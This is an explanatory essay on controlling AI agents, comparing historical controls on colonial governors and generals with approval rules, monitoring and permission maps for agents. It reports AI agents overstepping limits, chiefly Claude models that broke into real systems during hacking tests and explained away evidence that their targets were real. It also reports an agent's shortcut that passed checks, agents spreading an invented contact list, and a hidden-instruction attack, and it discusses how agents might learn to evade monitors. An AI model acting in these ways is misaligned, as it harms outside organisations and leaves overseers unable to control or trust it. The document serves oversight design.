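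Real logs can be long even for a trivial job. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. A typical reader would need about half an hour to check the two city names by reading that log.

### Right answers from wrong methods

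Passi and Singh did part of their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group.

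The agent used one fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the figures fell within the accepted range. The scientists at first counted the run as a success and found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent reached its result. The lead researcher, whom the study calls Ryo, described the answer as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Armies made a similar mistake when they judged an officer's disobedience by whether he won.

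Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. Ryo could check this quickly on a graph of the left and right legs' positions. The legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. But the check could miss a subtler error. One programming language counts from zero and another from one, so an agent moving data between them could shift every label by one video frame. The program would run without errors and the graph would still look plausible.

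The study covers tests in a single laboratory and gives no failure rate, so it cannot show how often agents make such mistakes. The reviewers needed expert knowledge as well as access to the log, since someone who knew nothing about flies could have read every line and missed the problem. Passi and Singh warn that users without the time, knowledge or power to supervise an agent may still take the blame for its failures.

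### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

Agents can now do far more work before a person sees a result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this with the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

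In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

The 27 hours are the time a person would take, and an agent may finish much sooner. A user who looks only at finished work would be checking more than three working days of human effort at once. The model also fails half of the tasks at that length, so the user has to work out which ones failed.

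AI progress is less impressive on tasks where computers cannot check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human reviewers matter most on work like this because no automatic test can replace them.

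### Break-ins during security tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. All four happened during tests of hacking ability, in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models with internet access. The runs lasted from about 10 to 34 hours, so some could have ended before a daily review.

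The models saw plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped its attack when it worked out that the internet was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name.

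In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, largely because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. It later decided that what the models wrote was not enough to support such strong claims about what they believed. By then, its staff had rerun Mythos 5 from different points in the record with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the situation was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unmistakable, when it stopped. Opus 4.7 was easier to stop, and attacked far less often when the staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

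The instructions had not stated which systems were off limits, so the limit the models crossed was only implied. Anthropic plainly did not want real break-ins. It is less clear whether the models knew about the limit, or whether "knew" is even the right word. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that calling agents "rogue" treats them as human and obscures more important issues. "Overstepping" avoids some of that difficulty because it describes the act, not the motive. But Anthropic still needs to know whether a model misread the evidence or disregarded it, since clearer instructions would help more with misreading.

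Anthropic was slow to find all the incidents. It identified three by reviewing 141,006 past test runs, but the search missed some runs that also had internet access. The company came across these in August, while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed these and found no further incidents of similar severity. At one minute per record, reviewing them would have taken one person about 80 years of full-time work.

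Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins. Its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, which is encouraging, but the test may overstate their reliability because Anthropic already knew what they had to catch. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the surroundings as simulated. Russian ministers had a similar problem in 1865 with General Chernyaev, whose reports were their main source on the danger he claimed to be confronting.

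The company that built the models found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. METR has begun an independent investigation. The company's findings apply only to these four incidents. Moody describes OpenAI agents that used an old German-language wiki as a message board to work together on tasks, and made edits under a name nearly identical to an administrator's.

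### Why METR judged the risk low

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment (their tendency to act against their developers' intentions) posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

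The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Some examples Anthropic had left out of its public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

A judgement based on models' limited capabilities needs frequent updating when their time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" that August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

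Growing capabilities can also delay a release. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the launch of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after it determined that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" threshold in the company's safety framework. This label, which OpenAI had not given to any earlier model, means that a model may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. GPT-6 Astra had done better than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests, so a model can become more dangerous even as its behavior improves.

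### How AI agents differ from governors and generals

Colonial officials and officers had careers to protect, friends in the capital and personal ambitions. Cecil Rhodes recruited the sons of influential families, and Chernyaev could hope for a medal. An AI agent has no career to protect. In the four break-ins, Anthropic found that models had pursued their assigned tasks too single-mindedly. This resembles Guderian's race to the coast more than a Company captain's private trading.

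A principal can also keep far better records of an AI agent than of a human official. The governor of Ceylon could leave the banknotes out of his telegrams, but software can log an agent's actions automatically. The agent's reasons are harder to record because a model's written reasoning does not include everything that affects its choices. Passi and Singh warn that explanations it produces afterwards can also be incomplete or wrong. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that respected limits better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests but was harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

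Principals can pause AI systems and run them again from an earlier point. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that kind in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. Principals can also rerun a system with a clearer instruction to see whether it would have stopped, and Anthropic did almost exactly that with Mythos 5. Nobody can test whether a clearer telegram would have stopped Chernyaev in 1865.

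Retraining has no close human equivalent either. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. But Anthropic could not find a single cause for the faulty reasoning, so it cannot be sure the problem is fixed. The newer models took the harmful action only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so nobody knows how well the result predicts what they would do in a real system.

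Copies of a model can all fail at once because they can share a fault. Suppose 1,000 officers each have an independent 1 percent chance of overstepping in a certain situation. About ten probably will, and the others may notice. If 1,000 copies of a model run at once, with a 1 percent chance that they share a fault that makes them all overstep in that situation, the average is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance that none will overstep and a 1 percent chance that all will. A second copy is also a poor check on the first if it has the same fault. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs attacked the same real company.

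Copies do not always act alike, however. The research model that stopped its attack continued it in most reruns from the same record, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped by luck. Passing a test once proves little. If a fault appears once in 1,000 runs, testing the model 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of revealing it. If the tests miss it and customers run the model a million times, the fault will appear about 1,000 times.

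Principals couldn't easily verify the aims of human delegates either, but they could draw on a lifetime of experience with other people. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests.

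### Whether the economics of delegation applies to AI

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how far existing theories of delegation apply to AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a future in which AI systems pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want and gradually gain influence at people's expense. The economist Robin Hanson saw this as an ordinary delegation problem with an implausibly large loss for the principal. In most economic models, a delegate who knows more than the principal gains only a modest extra benefit, called an agency rent. Hanson argues that anyone who expects AI to be radically different has to show why.

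The models may be reassuring only because nearly all of them assume that the principal knows every action the delegate could take. In the fish market example, the buyer could order too many crates, but he could not do something the owner had never imagined. Many warnings about AI concern such unforeseen actions, and a model that rules them out by assumption cannot show that they are unlikely.

Models in which the principal is less capable than the delegate are also rare, and small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its conclusions. Most models rely on courts to enforce the contract, which might not work against a very powerful AI system. Agency rents measure what the delegate gains from the task. They leave out the harm AI systems might later do with the influence they have gained, which worries Christiano more.

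Hanson replies that the same complaint applies to any theory, since all theories simplify. Real employers often fail to foresee what their employees might do, and economists would have had good reason to model this if existing theory had missed something important. The lack of enforceable contracts may also matter less than it seems, because developers shape an AI system's aims through training and so may not need a court to enforce them. That argument depends on training working as intended, and Anthropic's failure to find the cause of Mythos 5's reasoning is a reason to doubt that it does.

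Both sides accept that economists could build models better suited to AI. Economists might use them to study whether competition between many copies keeps the delegate's gains small, or whether harder tasks and weaker monitoring increase those gains.

The 2026 break-ins give each side some support. The AI models kept to their assigned tasks and were reckless in the way many human delegates are, as Hanson would expect. But Anthropic had never tested a model in an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It had failed to imagine the situation in which its models would overstep, while most economic models assume that a principal foresees all such situations.

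## Which historical controls could work on AI agents

A company cannot foresee everything an AI agent might do, but it can decide in advance which acts need permission, how it will find out about the rest, and whether it will keep results it never authorised. Governments faced the same decisions with governors and generals, and eight of their controls have a practical counterpart for AI agents. Researchers have measured some of these controls' effects across many cases, but know others only from one or two episodes.

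Kolt uses the law and economics of delegation to examine AI versions of historical controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes controls that organisations can choose from based on the stakes and the cost.

Suppose an AI agent maintains an online shop's software overnight. It may restart programs, change code in a test copy and release changes that pass the tests, but it may not touch the customer database. At 2 a.m. it finds that the database's disk will be full by about 4 a.m., after which the shop cannot take orders. Deleting old order records would free enough space in seconds. The agent isn't allowed to do that, but an old settings file contains an administrator's password that would work. The duty engineer is asleep, and everyone else arrives at 8 a.m.

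### Prior approval for acts that nobody can undo

Britain banned unapproved wars in India unless an attack was threatened. The ban restrained Sir John Shore, but Lord Wellesley used the exception to conquer widely. Two cases are weak evidence, but they show the danger of letting a delegate decide when an exception applies.

The shop can take that decision away from the agent. Its agent could write the command to delete the records, but the database would not run it until the duty engineer approved. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and sending people the ones that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar. For the shop, the rules might look like this:

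| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a crashed program | Nothing to undo | Agent acts alone |
| Release a tested code change | Yes, by restoring the old version | Agent acts, engineer checks in the morning |
| Delete order records | Only if a good backup exists | Engineer approves first |
| Send customer data to another company | No | Engineer and a manager approve first |

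Shore would have waited months for an answer, but a telephone call might wake the engineer in ten minutes, well before the disk fills up. If nobody answers, the shop loses orders between four and eight. The shop should decide beforehand whether it can accept that loss, because letting the agent declare its own emergencies would give it the same exception Wellesley had.

Approval by habit is a more serious problem. People who supervise a system that is usually right come to trust it too much, and repeated requests tire them until they approve without thinking. Some stop paying attention and eventually lose the skill to judge the work. Reid and colleagues call this "oversight saturation" and warn that it can set in long before any failure reveals it. The records still look normal during this time because approvals keep arriving on schedule.

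A reviewer can therefore catch more harmful requests when asked to review fewer requests overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes 200 requests a night and two are harmful. A tired reviewer who catches a quarter of the harmful ones lets 1.5 through on average. If software sends the reviewer only the 20 riskiest requests, the reviewer has time to read them and might catch 90 percent of the harmful ones. Even if the software misses one harmful request in five, an average of only 0.56 a night get through.

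An organisation can also check whether its reviewers still read requests carefully. Reid and colleagues propose limiting each reviewer's load and recording how long decisions take and how often reviewers overrule the agent. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. It can also plant known-bad requests and count how many the reviewers stop. A precise estimate requires many planted requests, since a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. Reserving some decisions for people helps them stay in practice.

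Reviewers may do better still by approving the agent's plan before it starts. In a study by Barrak that Reid and colleagues cite, one AI agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The shop's engineer could read a one-page plan at six in the evening, but it would not cover problems that arose overnight, such as a disk that starts filling up at two in the morning.

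### Monitoring that pauses the agent before it calls anyone

Unauthorised conquests were much rarer in territory that had a telegraph station. This is the best-measured of the eight lessons, although other changes arrived with the telegraph and may explain part of the difference. It supports shortening the time between an agent's report and its overseer's response, but the response still has to arrive before the agent has finished acting.

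For the shop, that means pausing the agent before calling the engineer. Monitoring software could pause the agent as soon as it tries the administrator's password.

The pause also has to reach any helpers, which are other agents that an agent starts to do part of a job. Reid and colleagues warn that helpers can keep running after someone stops the first agent. They recommend that a shutdown order pass automatically from each agent to its helpers, and that every helper have a time limit in case the order never arrives.

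Whether people will tolerate this control depends on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose the agent acts every ten seconds and each pause takes 15 minutes to clear. If the monitor wrongly stops one action in a thousand, the agent loses about 40 minutes of an eight-hour night. If it wrongly stops one in a hundred, the agent loses nearly four hours and the engineer gets about 15 calls. The engineer will then soon start approving actions out of habit again, without checking them.

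Only software can keep up with an AI agent all night, so the monitor will often be another AI model. Kolt calls this approach promising but potentially perilous, because the monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent, and people who trust it will rely on the agent more. Simple rules can handle some of the monitoring more safely. Blocking a particular password requires no judgement, so the shop can use the AI monitor only for acts that no simple rule covers.

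Developers can also make a good monitor less reliable by training agents on its verdicts. An agent that is rewarded when the monitor raises no alarm may learn to evade detection instead of avoiding the forbidden act. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping the monitor's scores out of any training signal. Developers then lose an obvious way to improve the agent, but the absence of an alarm remains useful evidence about its behavior.

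A delay gives people more time to object. Reid and colleagues suggest a waiting period before agents' transactions become final. Similarly, the shop could hold deleted records for a day before erasing them. That would protect it from many mistakes, but it wouldn't solve tonight's problem, because the held records would still fill the disk.

### Information that the agent does not supply

In 1886 two traders in Ceylon telegraphed the governor about an official who was horsewhipping people, which the official was unlikely to report himself. This was a single incident, but the CIA's detention programme, where overseers relied on the agency's own account of its results, is another well-documented case that suggests overseers need information from sources other than those they oversee.

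Suppose the shop's agent uses the password and writes in its morning report that it "freed space by clearing obsolete files". This is roughly true, and an engineer skimming the report would see nothing wrong. The database's own log would show the deletion, as long as the agent cannot edit it. Kolt describes a proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues to combine such logs with real-time surveillance and with identifiers that show when an AI agent was involved. Without an identifier, the log would list only "administrator" as the user who deleted the records.

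Agents can also mislead one another. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. When another agent was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with a suitable name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days. People repeatedly told them there was no such list, but this did not stop them because they kept returning to their own records. Labelling each file with its author and source would have made the empty one easier to recognise.

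Asking a second AI model to check the report is cheap but gives less assurance than it seems to. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Two models that agree may therefore share a mistake. A different kind of evidence is more useful, such as the backup system's count of order records each evening and morning.

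More sources also mean more to read, and nobody at the shop will read a whole night's database log. Passi and Singh argue for "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, meaning the few signs that let a person recognise a failure in time to act. An engineer can spot one such sign, a fall of 400,000 order records overnight, in seconds. But someone has to choose the signs in advance, and a count of records would not reveal that the agent had changed records without deleting any.

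### Undoing useful results

The case for reversing unauthorised acts rests on a few well-documented careers, and nobody has measured how much reversal deters the next delegate. Russia rewarded Mikhail Chernyaev for one unauthorised conquest, and he soon made another. But France refused to keep an earlier conquest, and this did not deter Commander Rivière.

Suppose the agent deletes records that nobody needed, and the shop opens as usual because of it. The engineer still restores them from backup to a larger disk, changes the password and logs a breach. If the shop wants the old records gone, someone with authority deletes them the following week.

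That looks like a wasted morning, and an AI agent has no career for the reversal to threaten. Kolt makes the related point that penalties are hard to apply to AI agents because the agents do not, by default, value money or freedom. Building in those values could backfire, because an agent that wanted money would have interests that conflict with its user's, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

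But reversal can still influence the people who choose and train the agents. If the shop ranks agents by how many hours the site stayed open, last night's agent ranks above one that woke the engineer and lost 20 minutes of sales. The shop will then keep the agent that broke the rule, and a developer that trains on the same score will reward breaking it. Recording the night as a failure prevents both. It also shows the engineers that the rule still applies when breaking it helps.

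The law gives companies another reason not to simply keep the benefit. Kolt notes that under American agency law, a principal who ratifies a delegate's wrongful act is liable for it. Kolt proposes such rules as a guide for AI, not as law that already applies to it.

Sometimes undoing the result of a breach would do more harm than the breach did. If the agent had used the password to close a security hole, reopening the hole would expose customers. The shop should leave the repair in place until an engineer has checked or replaced it, but it should still record the breach.

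### Purpose and limits in the same instruction

Under mission command, commanders told officers the purpose of their orders, but this worked badly when the purpose was too broad to rule anything out. The evidence is mainly historians' close studies of particular divisions and campaigns, which offer more than a single case would but don't measure how often stating a purpose helped.

"Keep the shop taking orders" is a similarly broad aim. A better instruction would add that the agent must not open the customer database. If the agent couldn't keep taking orders without opening it, the instruction would tell it to stop, telephone the engineer and, if nobody answers by 3.50, show customers a page saying that orders are paused. American army doctrine favours action when an officer is unsure whether to ask. An AI agent that is about to cross a stated limit should stop and ask, because the shop has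 much less reason to trust its judgement than the army has to trust an officer's.

Kolt explains that the long-established law of agency expects a delegate to interpret instructions reasonably and, in some circumstances, to ask for clarification. Some AI researchers hope to get AI agents to do the same by making them uncertain about what their users want. But each question takes up the principal's time, so a delegate who asks about everything is of little use.

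A rough calculation shows when the agent should ask. Suppose waiting for the engineer costs the shop £2,000, while wrongly deleting records would cost £500,000. The agent should ask whenever the chance that deletion is a mistake exceeds 0.4 percent (2,000 ÷ 500,000). If a mistaken restart would lose the shop £100 at most, asking about it is never worth £2,000. An agent that has to stop and ask only about conflicts with a stated limit keeps most of its initiative, though the shop will sometimes lose sales while waiting for approval of a harmless deletion.

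The duty also works only if the agent recognises the conflict. In the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic's models saw evidence that their targets were real and explained it away. An agent could similarly decide that old order records are not part of "the customer database".

Software can catch some of these cases without relying on the agent's interpretation. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one agent asks another to book a flight for an employee. If the request is written in ordinary prose, the booking agent guesses the departure city and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with an empty box for the airport makes it stop and ask instead. The shop could require a permission number before any program opens the database, and check the number against its own list in case the agent makes one up.

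### Written authorisation from a named person

Nobody could establish who above the CIA had approved the plots against Castro, and US presidents must now approve covert operations in writing. This requirement made responsibility easier to trace, but the evidence comes from a handful of scandals, and nobody has shown that it made abuses rarer.

The shop's version is a short record stating that a named engineer allows this agent to delete order records more than five years old, tonight only, before 5 a.m. An instruction like "Do whatever it takes to keep the site up" would be as hard to interpret afterwards as the CIA's old directives. The record must also exist before the agent acts, whereas President Reagan's approval of the arms shipment to Iran was recorded after the shipment.

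Many computer systems make such records worthless because people and programs share accounts. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every agent its own identity and tying it to a named owner who answers for how the agent is set up. They also want software to check an agent's authority at each sensitive act. In their example, a company lets a purchasing agent spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Because the seller is another company, the buyer cannot simply cancel and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

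A named person can easily become a scapegoat. An engineer who gets a call at 2 a.m. and has three minutes to read a request may be one. Passi and Singh say that companies should assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. If the engineer cannot safely refuse a request, the person named on the record should be the manager who made the arrangement.

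Signing for one act should not make the signer responsible for everything. Kolt suggests dividing liability among those who build, provide and use an agent according to who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. Agency law already holds principals responsible for carelessly choosing or supervising a delegate. The engineer would be responsible for approving the deletion, and the shop for the password in the settings file. Under another rule, principals are less liable for delegates they control less. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that applying this rule to AI would reward companies for leaving their agents unsupervised.

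### A map of everything the agent can reach

The National Security Agency's software violated a court's rule for years while nobody at the agency understood the whole system. Court records document this failure in detail. The FBI also searched restricted data by accident, which suggests that the problem is not limited to the NSA.

A map for the shop's agent would list every file, account, program and other agent it can reach, and show which of these it is allowed to use. Drawing the map would probably have revealed the password that let the agent into a database the written rules barred it from using. Removing that password takes a minute and limits the agent's access more effectively than adding another written instruction.

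The map must include indirect routes. Suppose a second agent manages the shop's backups and is allowed to delete old records. The maintenance agent could ask it to clear space, and it might comply because AI models tend to treat a request from another agent as legitimate. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing an agent's permissions each time it hands work to another agent, and checking whether the person behind the request has the authority for each sensitive act.

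No map can cover every combination of tools. Twelve tools make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and an agent may use some of them in ways nobody considered. It may also acquire new connections while working. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated this with hidden instructions that caused an agent to set up a new chat connection, through which an attacker's program could send it messages.

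The practical answer is to list what the agent may reach and block everything else. The people maintaining the list then need to understand only the permitted connections, and a new connection stays blocked until somebody adds it. The shop loses some useful initiative, because its agent could not solve the problem lawfully by downloading a free program that compresses old files. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits restrict agents to narrower, more procedural tasks. They also report that many agents never get beyond the trial stage, because risk assessors will not approve a system whose possible actions they cannot list.

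### Wider authority as a record builds up

British colonial governors with social ties to the minister got better posts and collected less revenue, until an independent board took over appointments. This comparison is among the best measurements in the history of delegation, but it is only indirect evidence for promoting people on their record, because it shows the harm of promoting them for their connections.

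Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of treating an agent like an apprentice, gathering evidence about it over time instead of assessing it once at the start. The shop's agent might spend its first month only suggesting repairs. It could then restart programs on its own, and later release code. Unlike an apprentice, an AI system can't be held answerable for what it does, so a person has to remain accountable at every stage.

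A clean record is weak evidence unless it is long. After 100 nights without a breach, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent a night, or 11 breaches a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean nights, or more than eight years. The shop could collect evidence faster by running many copies of the agent on recordings of past nights, although an agent may behave differently when it judges that it is being tested.

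The content of the record matters as much as its length. If the shop counts only the nights when the site stayed open, it will promote a lucky rule-breaker, as armies promoted officers whose disobedience happened to end in victory. The shop should also count attempts to cross a limit, including those the software blocked. It should keep separate records for different kinds of work, because a hundred good restarts are weak evidence of how the agent would handle customer data.

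When the developer replaces the model behind an agent, the agent's track record belongs to the old model. Developers release new models so often that sending each one back to the first stage would keep the agent on permanent probation. Letting the new version inherit full authority would defeat the purpose of keeping a record. A reasonable compromise is to move it down one stage and have it work through the old version's hardest nights of work in a test copy of the system before it moves back up. The record should also be able to reduce an agent's authority, with automatic demotion after any serious breach.

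Emergencies are the hardest to cover, because the disk may not fill up once in the first hundred nights. The shop can stage an emergency by filling the disk of a test copy, leaving a password in a settings file and watching what the agent does. Passing that test would justify letting the agent handle more repairs alone. Deleting customer records should still require the duty engineer's approval, because even a one percent chance of a mistake would cost the shop £5,000 on average, more than twice the £2,000 cost of waking the engineer.
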